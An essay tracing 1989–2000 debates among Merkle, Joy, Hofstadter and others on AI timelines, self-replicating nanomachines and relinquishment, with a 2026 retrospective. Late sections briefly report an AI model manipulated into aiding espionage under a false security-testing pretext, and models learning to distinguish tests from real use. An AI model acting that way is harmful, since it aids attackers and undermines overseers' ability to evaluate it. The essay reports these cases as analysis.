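Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician active in cryonics, objected almost at once. He asked what an estimate of computing power was good for, since someone would still have to write the software and find an architecture that connected the gates so that they did what a brain does. He added that raw speed predicts little, because a computer designed for one problem can be slow at another, and that much of what programmers knew about ordinary computers would be useless on a massively parallel one.

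On 28 June 1989 Merkle replied in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* that "both these problems will be solved". As a last resort, he wrote, people could copy the brain. Once they could image one with molecular precision, they would work out what each small region did, build a device that did the same, and connect the devices as the brain connects its regions. The resulting machine would have human abilities even if no one understood the "grand pattern". But he thought researchers would more likely combine what they learned from brains with what they learned from trying to write intelligent programs.

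On speed, he answered that the brain proves a device of a certain size can do certain tasks, so a device with a million times the capacity, designed for the same tasks, could do them a million times faster or do a million at once. This reasoning is sound if people have the design. He conceded that he was "assuming I can peek at your design", but Donaldson's complaint was that nobody had it.

Eleven years later, at Stanford, Holland raised the same difficulty. He said that software had not followed Moore's law, and that predictions thirty years ahead fail unless they rest on strong theory. He compared machine intelligence with fusion power. Governments had spent billions on fusion over five decades without getting very far, and he thought this was because the theory wasn't good enough.

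In his objection, Koza said he had tried to evolve programs that imitated a tiny piece of human perception or intelligence, perhaps as much as a brain does in one second, and found that each attempt took about 10¹⁵ operations. The only surviving record of this "brain second" is the recollection of a listener who admitted to being fuzzy on the details, but the figure fits Koza's published work. In *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop*, Bennett, Koza and colleagues tallied 23 runs of genetic programming that had produced results to rival those of human engineers, such as electronic filters and amplifiers. On average, a run took three and a half days and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ computer cycles.

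Koza's 10¹⁵ and Carlsmith's measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer must be to run a finished mind, while Koza counted the computation needed to find a program by breeding millions of candidates and discarding nearly all of them. At least one member of the Extropians list confused the two and answered Koza by pointing to a computer under construction that would do 10¹⁵ operations per second.

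The better reply is that people only have to find a program once. Kurzweil made this point at the symposium, and Robert Bradbury made it on the mailing list four days later. Training is the long and expensive part, Bradbury wrote, and once people can copy the result, "intelligence is going to be very cheap". This doesn't make the search any shorter, but hardware has since taken care of much of that. At Koza's price, thirty years of brain seconds would cost about 10²⁴ operations, which the Abilene site could get through in 11 minutes at its peak 8-bit speed. (Nobody could really assemble a mind from separately evolved seconds.)

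### What training achieved

Researchers got around the software problem by having computers find most of the software. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that determine how simple units pass signals to one another. The computer runs the network on a great many examples of a task, such as predicting the next word in a text, and after each batch changes the numbers slightly so that the network does better. As Bradbury expected, finding the software takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ floating-point operations to train and about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture.

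Merkle's last resort, scanning a brain with molecular precision, proved unnecessary. His preferred route was closer to what happened, since neural networks took their basic idea from nerve cells, but neuroscience contributed much less to their design than he had expected. Holland was right that no existing theory could predict the date, but wrong that progress had to wait for one. Engineers built capable systems first, and researchers are still trying to explain how they work.

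By September 2026, AIs outperformed most humans "at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge", according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in *LLMs and self-referentiality*. In some fields they had surpassed the experts. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working nonstop for a century. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

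A month later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimization problems. Nobody seems to dispute that this proof is original. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

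These machines are superhuman in the sense that they proved theorems the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Merkle had written that a future personal computer could solve any problem that humanity could solve if everyone dropped everything else to work on it. The machines of 2026 fill data centres, and nobody has shown that they match all of humanity on such a wide range of problems, but they did reach the frontier of mathematics using silicon chips.

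They can also fail at things most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Merkle and Moravec had based their estimates on the retina, the best-understood part of the brain's machinery, but copying how it processes spots and edges fell far short of seeing as well as a person does.

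### Replicators were supposed to come first

In 2004, Freitas and Merkle wrote that basic replicators could probably come "long before an AI can be built". This forecast about the order of events is much easier to check than Merkle's dates.

They based their argument on how much computing each would need. A robot doing the job of a red blood cell might need only 1,000 operations per second, and one that repaired cells would need no more than a billion. They put human-equivalent AI at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. Replicators also take little information to describe. The ones they surveyed, including living things and computer programs, took at most 10¹² bits to specify, and the simplest programs took fewer than 1,000. They also pointed out that the first replicators on Earth may have appeared 0.8 billion years after the planet formed, while human intelligence took at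 least another 3.5 billion.

AI advanced faster than replicators, the reverse of the predicted order. By the end of 2026 AI was proving famous conjectures, while the leading work on mechanosynthesis had produced a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. AI still misread simple pictures, so one could argue that it wasn't yet the human-equivalent AI Freitas and Merkle had in mind, and that replicators could still come first. But it's hard to see how they could now do so by a long way.

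The evolutionary argument was weak because natural selection can't begin until something copies itself. Replicators therefore had to come before intelligence on Earth, however hard either was to make, but engineers don't have to follow that order. The comparison of computing needs was a better argument, but computing wasn't the main difficulty for replicators. A replicator may need only a tiny program, but nobody can make its parts. AI researchers needed far more computing power, but they could buy it from an industry that was already making better chips every couple of years for other customers. Replicator development had no similar commercial support, because a half-finished replicator has no customers.

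### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter, who organized the symposium, has revised his expectations more than Merkle's surviving statements suggest Merkle has. He never thought machine intelligence impossible in principle, but he told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast interview, that he had expected it to take hundreds of years for anything to come even remotely close to a human mind. By the time of the interview, he thought machines would soon eclipse humanity. Part of him thought it would take five years and part of him twenty, though he admitted he had no way of knowing. He said it was "a very traumatic experience" to see one's core beliefs start collapsing.

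The design of language models was one surprise for Hofstadter. He had long argued that a self arises from what he calls a strange loop, in which a system comes to represent itself. In a language model, signals pass through the network in only one direction for each word it produces, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that. This description is slightly too simple, because the model takes in its own output before producing the next word. Aaronson, who had learned from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that self-reference would be the secret of AI, dismisses that step as ordinary feedback. He points out that nobody had to build self-reference into these systems, although they can discuss it better than most people.

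Hofstadter also changed his view of consciousness. In an earlier *Economist* article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he wrote that even a network with flexible concepts would not be conscious unless it came to know itself as well as people know themselves. In the 2023 interview, he instead described a slippery slope in which meaningful words imply ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He didn't know how far down the slope the machines already were.

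Hofstadter's reaction shows how far AI had exceeded the expectations of one of the better-informed people in the room in 2000, but it isn't independent evidence about what AI can do, since he was reacting to the same systems as everyone else. He had wanted the symposium to ask who "we" would be. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he had made this question the title of an essay in about 1993, with the year 2493 in it. He changed the year to 2093 a few years later, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to change it to 2033.

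## The dispute with Bill Joy over dangerous technologies

Joy began to fear nanotechnology when he came to believe it would work. Physicists had once convinced him that it might not, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also thought the breakthrough leading to assemblers, Drexler's proposed machines for building things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. This didn't follow from what Hasslacher had told him, since molecules can be wired into a circuit without an assembler, and the 20 years passed without one being built. But Merkle largely shared Joy's expectations, and their dispute was over what people should do.

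### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy started from the fact that engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots could all copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. In nanotechnology, the fear of runaway copying is called "grey goo", after a warning in Drexler's 1986 book that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

He then argued that such weapons would come within reach of individuals. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require little except knowledge, which people can copy freely. At Stanford, according to one attendee, he added that just a few of the world's millions of dangerously disturbed people could doom everyone by brewing a pathogen in a basement. He concluded that people must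 give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Part of Joy's argument has held up well. In 2017, Canadian virologists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, so materials are no longer much of an obstacle. But the team had years of experience with this family of viruses, and in saying "knowledge alone" Joy overlooks the skill that people acquire only in a laboratory.

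The same attendee recalled Joy putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Joy may have been repeating other people's numbers. His article cited personal estimates from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which implies a risk below 50 percent. Together, these roughly match the range the attendee remembered.

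### Offence and defence

Merkle first answered that people needed research to find out whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. He developed the point nine months later in IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotechnology* (2001), writing that surveillance systems could spot an arms build-up early and that self-copying factories could produce defences in huge quantities.

The same factories could turn out weapons just as fast, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Joy reportedly asked Merkle which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle replied that he wasn't sure. The Integrity Papers describes the question as being about nanotechnology and says that Merkle "fudged" the reply. "Not sure" is an honest answer and a fair reason to do research, but the research might show that attackers have the advantage. By then the knowledge would exist, and Joy's central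 argument was that nobody can take it back.

Freitas (2000), Merkle's colleague at Zyvex, estimated how much warning defenders would have of grey goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He assumed that converting a kilogram of living matter would take about 100 million joules, roughly the heat from burning two kilograms of petrol. Machines that consumed the biosphere quickly would therefore release enough heat to be detected. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold of immediate detection, would need some 20 months to finish. The estimate depends on the energy figure, because more efficient machines could work faster without being detected.

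Detecting the machines helps only if defenders have a way to fight them. Drexler had proposed a shield of other nanomachines that would act like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that such a shield could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

Moravec also compared society's defences to an immune system, but more broadly. The first living things had no immune systems, he told the Stanford audience, and defences evolved only after some organisms began eating others. Knowledge of dynamite-making spread everywhere, and society developed ways to cope. If somebody released an engineered disease, he said, a thousand times as many people would work to defeat it as had created it. He admitted that there "may be considerable damage" first.

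The Covid-19 pandemic showed both how quickly people can develop a defense and how much harm a new disease can still do. Researchers had a vaccine in use within a year of publishing the virus's genome, much faster than for any earlier new disease. Still, the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. An immune system also protects only those who survive the first attack, and Joy worried about a first attack that would kill everyone.

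Defensive research has dangers of its own. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

### Machines that wait for instructions

Merkle had a more specific answer for accidents, the broadcast architecture. Drexler's original assembler, like a living cell, was to carry complete plans for making another one. Freitas and Merkle wanted to remove the plans. The small machine would be little more than an arm, and a large computer outside would send it one instruction at a time, for example as pulses of pressure. The arm would eventually build a second arm, and both would then follow the same instructions to build two more. Thirty rounds of doubling would turn one arm into about a billion, and the operator could then change the instructions so that they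 all started making products.

An arm of this kind can't run wild because it gets its instructions from an outside signal and stops when the signal stops. Zyvex was working on a larger version that also depended on outside power and on parts laid out in known positions. Merkle wrote that one of these arms, cut off from its supplies, would work about as well as a factory robot dropped in a forest. The danger does depend on the design, so there was some sense in the wisecrack that annoyed one listener at Stanford, when Merkle asked whether Joy's dangerous nanomachines would use the broadcast architecture or some other one.

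The listener had two doubts about the design. One was that anybody who could send the machines false instructions could make them do harm. Freitas and Merkle's favourite comparison, with the living cell, supports him. A cell's nucleus broadcasts instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build whatever proteins the instructions specify, and viruses exploit this arrangement by inserting instructions of their own. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle printed, noticed the parallel and wondered whether cells had evolved a form of encryption against viruses. Encrypted instructions were among the safeguards in the Foresight Institute's guidelines for developers, which Merkle helped to draft.

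Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, replied that a broadcast system has far fewer controllers to protect, and that each can have more backup because it doesn't have to be tiny. This protects well against breakdowns but less well against sabotage, since anyone who captures a controller can command every machine that receives its signals. The defenders could still stop the machines by shutting off the transmitter, which isn't possible with a virus.

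The listener also doubted that leaving the instructions out would save much, since a technology that can build such an arm could presumably also build it a small memory. This suggests a worse problem, which is that somebody could put the instructions back. The broadcast architecture prevents accidents among people who choose to use it, but it can't stop anyone from building something else.

Grey goo would need more than stored plans, however. Freitas and Merkle quoted an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that listed four other abilities a free-living replicator would need: moving around, keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light, digesting whatever it found into usable raw materials, and building copies from them. A factory arm fed with purified chemicals might have only the last of these. Adding the others would take a great deal of deliberate engineering, so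 an accident is much less likely than Joy supposed. But Freitas and Merkle conceded that grey goo seems physically possible.

### Who remains after a ban

In an interview with the magazine *Ubiquity* on 27 June 2000, Merkle argued that banning the technology would make things worse. Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* reproduces the central passage. Relinquishment, he said, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He argued that if 99.99 percent of people obey, the 0.01 percent who develop the technology will be the least responsible.

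Joy's own premises strengthen this argument, because if a few malicious people are enough to cause great harm, a ban that misses a few people fails. His best reply is that those few would depend on knowledge that everybody else produces, so a ban on the research could leave them with nothing to misuse.

Merkle's own earlier writing supports that reply. In 1997, he wrote that molecular manufacturing would arrive much later if people didn't pursue it systematically. If he was right, a ten-thousandth of the world's researchers, working in secret, would probably take a very long time to develop it. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could then delay the technology by decades, although it would also delay the medical benefits that Merkle cared about.

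The history of weapons partly supports each man. Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led on to an international treaty in 1972. He wanted to verify his own ban with a system like the treaty's, on a much larger scale. But the treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as we would expect if Merkle is right. However, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could make them. Those controls are imperfect, but they have kept the number down. Each country that goes without nuclear weapons reduces the danger, whereas one failure might be enough for a replicator to destroy the biosphere.

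Other critics thought Joy had overlooked existing restraints. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, described how protests, regulators and wary customers had within a few years checked genetically modified food, which both supporters and opponents had thought unstoppable. They quoted one disappointed supporter as calling the business "dead", but farmers now grow such crops on some 200 million hectares. Public resistance kept the crops out of much of Europe but did not end their use elsewhere, which suggests that social pressure can steer a profitable technology more easily than stop it.

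In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called the development of self-replicating technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. He had mocked Joy at Stanford with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. According to The Integrity Papers, he conceded half an hour later that developing everything without restraint was probably naive.

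Attendees never agreed on whether Merkle had answered Joy's points, but the two men later moved closer together. Freitas had proposed a moratorium on free-foraging artificial replicators as early as April 2000, and in 2004 he and Merkle called for an internationally enforced legal ban on replicators that were not safe by design. In late 2003 Joy said, much as Merkle might have, that the technologies would not stop on their own and that people should do all they could "to give the good guys a head start".

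If a ban is worthless unless everyone obeys it, as Merkle's side argued, then a ban on dangerous replicators is worthless too. Freitas and Merkle answered that responsible people would go on building the safe kinds, and would therefore have the knowledge and equipment to deal with anyone who broke the law. This answer is reasonable, but accepting it means abandoning the claim that an imperfect ban achieves nothing.

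### Who sets the tasks

Joy's third technology was robotics, and Merkle had thought about dangerous machine intelligence long before they met. In his reply to Donaldson in June 1989, Merkle wrote that he was "not impressed" by the fear that a thinking machine would turn on its makers like Frankenstein's monster. He was concerned instead that it would do more or less what they had built it to do, because somebody would choose its tasks, and that "might not even be someone we like very much".

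People have used AI in the way he feared. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. The model was following its users' instructions, though they had deceived it by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

Merkle's reason for dismissing the other danger is weaker now than it was in 2000. He assumed that a machine would do roughly what engineers designed it to do. Developers now train AI systems, and training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, took loss of control seriously. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving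 in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also found that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to learn from a test how a model will behave afterwards. AI advanced considerably during the rest of 2026, so the finding that systems lacked the abilities to escape control is more likely to be out of date than the finding that they were improving.

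### The case of mirror bacteria

Nobody has built a free-living artificial replicator, so the broadcast architecture remains untested. But scientists have tried a temporary form of relinquishment. In 1974, genetic engineers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference the following year replaced it with safety rules, which regulators later relaxed. A more recent proposal has no planned end and is closer to what Joy had in mind.

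Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It would work the same way internally, but other organisms' molecules would fit it badly. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't attack it. It could still feed on nutrients such as glycerol, which have no handedness. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, much like the tough artificial bacteria in Drexler's warning.

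In December 2024, 38 scientists described these dangers in a *Science* article, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life". They wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted a ban on research with that goal and asked funders not to support it. They did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One of the signers, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

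The scientists also considered a safeguard similar to one of Merkle's. Besides removing the instructions, Freitas and Merkle had proposed making replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature. Biologists can similarly engineer a bacterium to need a synthetic nutrient. The signers said that people shouldn't create mirror bacteria even with such protections, because the protections could fail and somebody could deliberately remove them. The same objection applies to the broadcast architecture.

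It is hard to decide where research on mirror molecules should stop. A mirror ribosome would let chemists produce mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, has argued that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that fear of them shouldn't hold back work on the molecules. Joy described this difficulty in 2000, when he wrote that great danger builds up through "small, individually sensible advances".

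The call not to make mirror bacteria is voluntary. Its signers thought that making one was at least a decade away and would take a large effort, so the call has not yet been tested on anyone close to succeeding. Forgoing the bacteria also gives up few benefits, because most of the expected ones come from mirror molecules. Merkle argued that a ban on nanotechnology would have to hold back people with "vast fortunes to be made", but mirror bacteria offer no such fortunes.

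### Proposals to stop AI

AI does offer such fortunes. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compared it with the genetic engineers' letter, but this time the leading laboratories carried on. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and there was strong public support for doing so.

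The usual objection to giving up a dangerous technology is the one Merkle raised in 2000. Verfassungsblog describes it as the common belief that developers who hold back would only leave the field to others with fewer scruples. That depends largely on whether governments can catch the others. In one way, AI is easier to control than the basement pathogens Joy feared, because training the strongest systems takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But Joy also warned in 2000 that verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to look more like legitimate work. In a data centre the two can use the same chips, so an inspector outside the building can't see whether they are training a forbidden system or serving ordinary customers.
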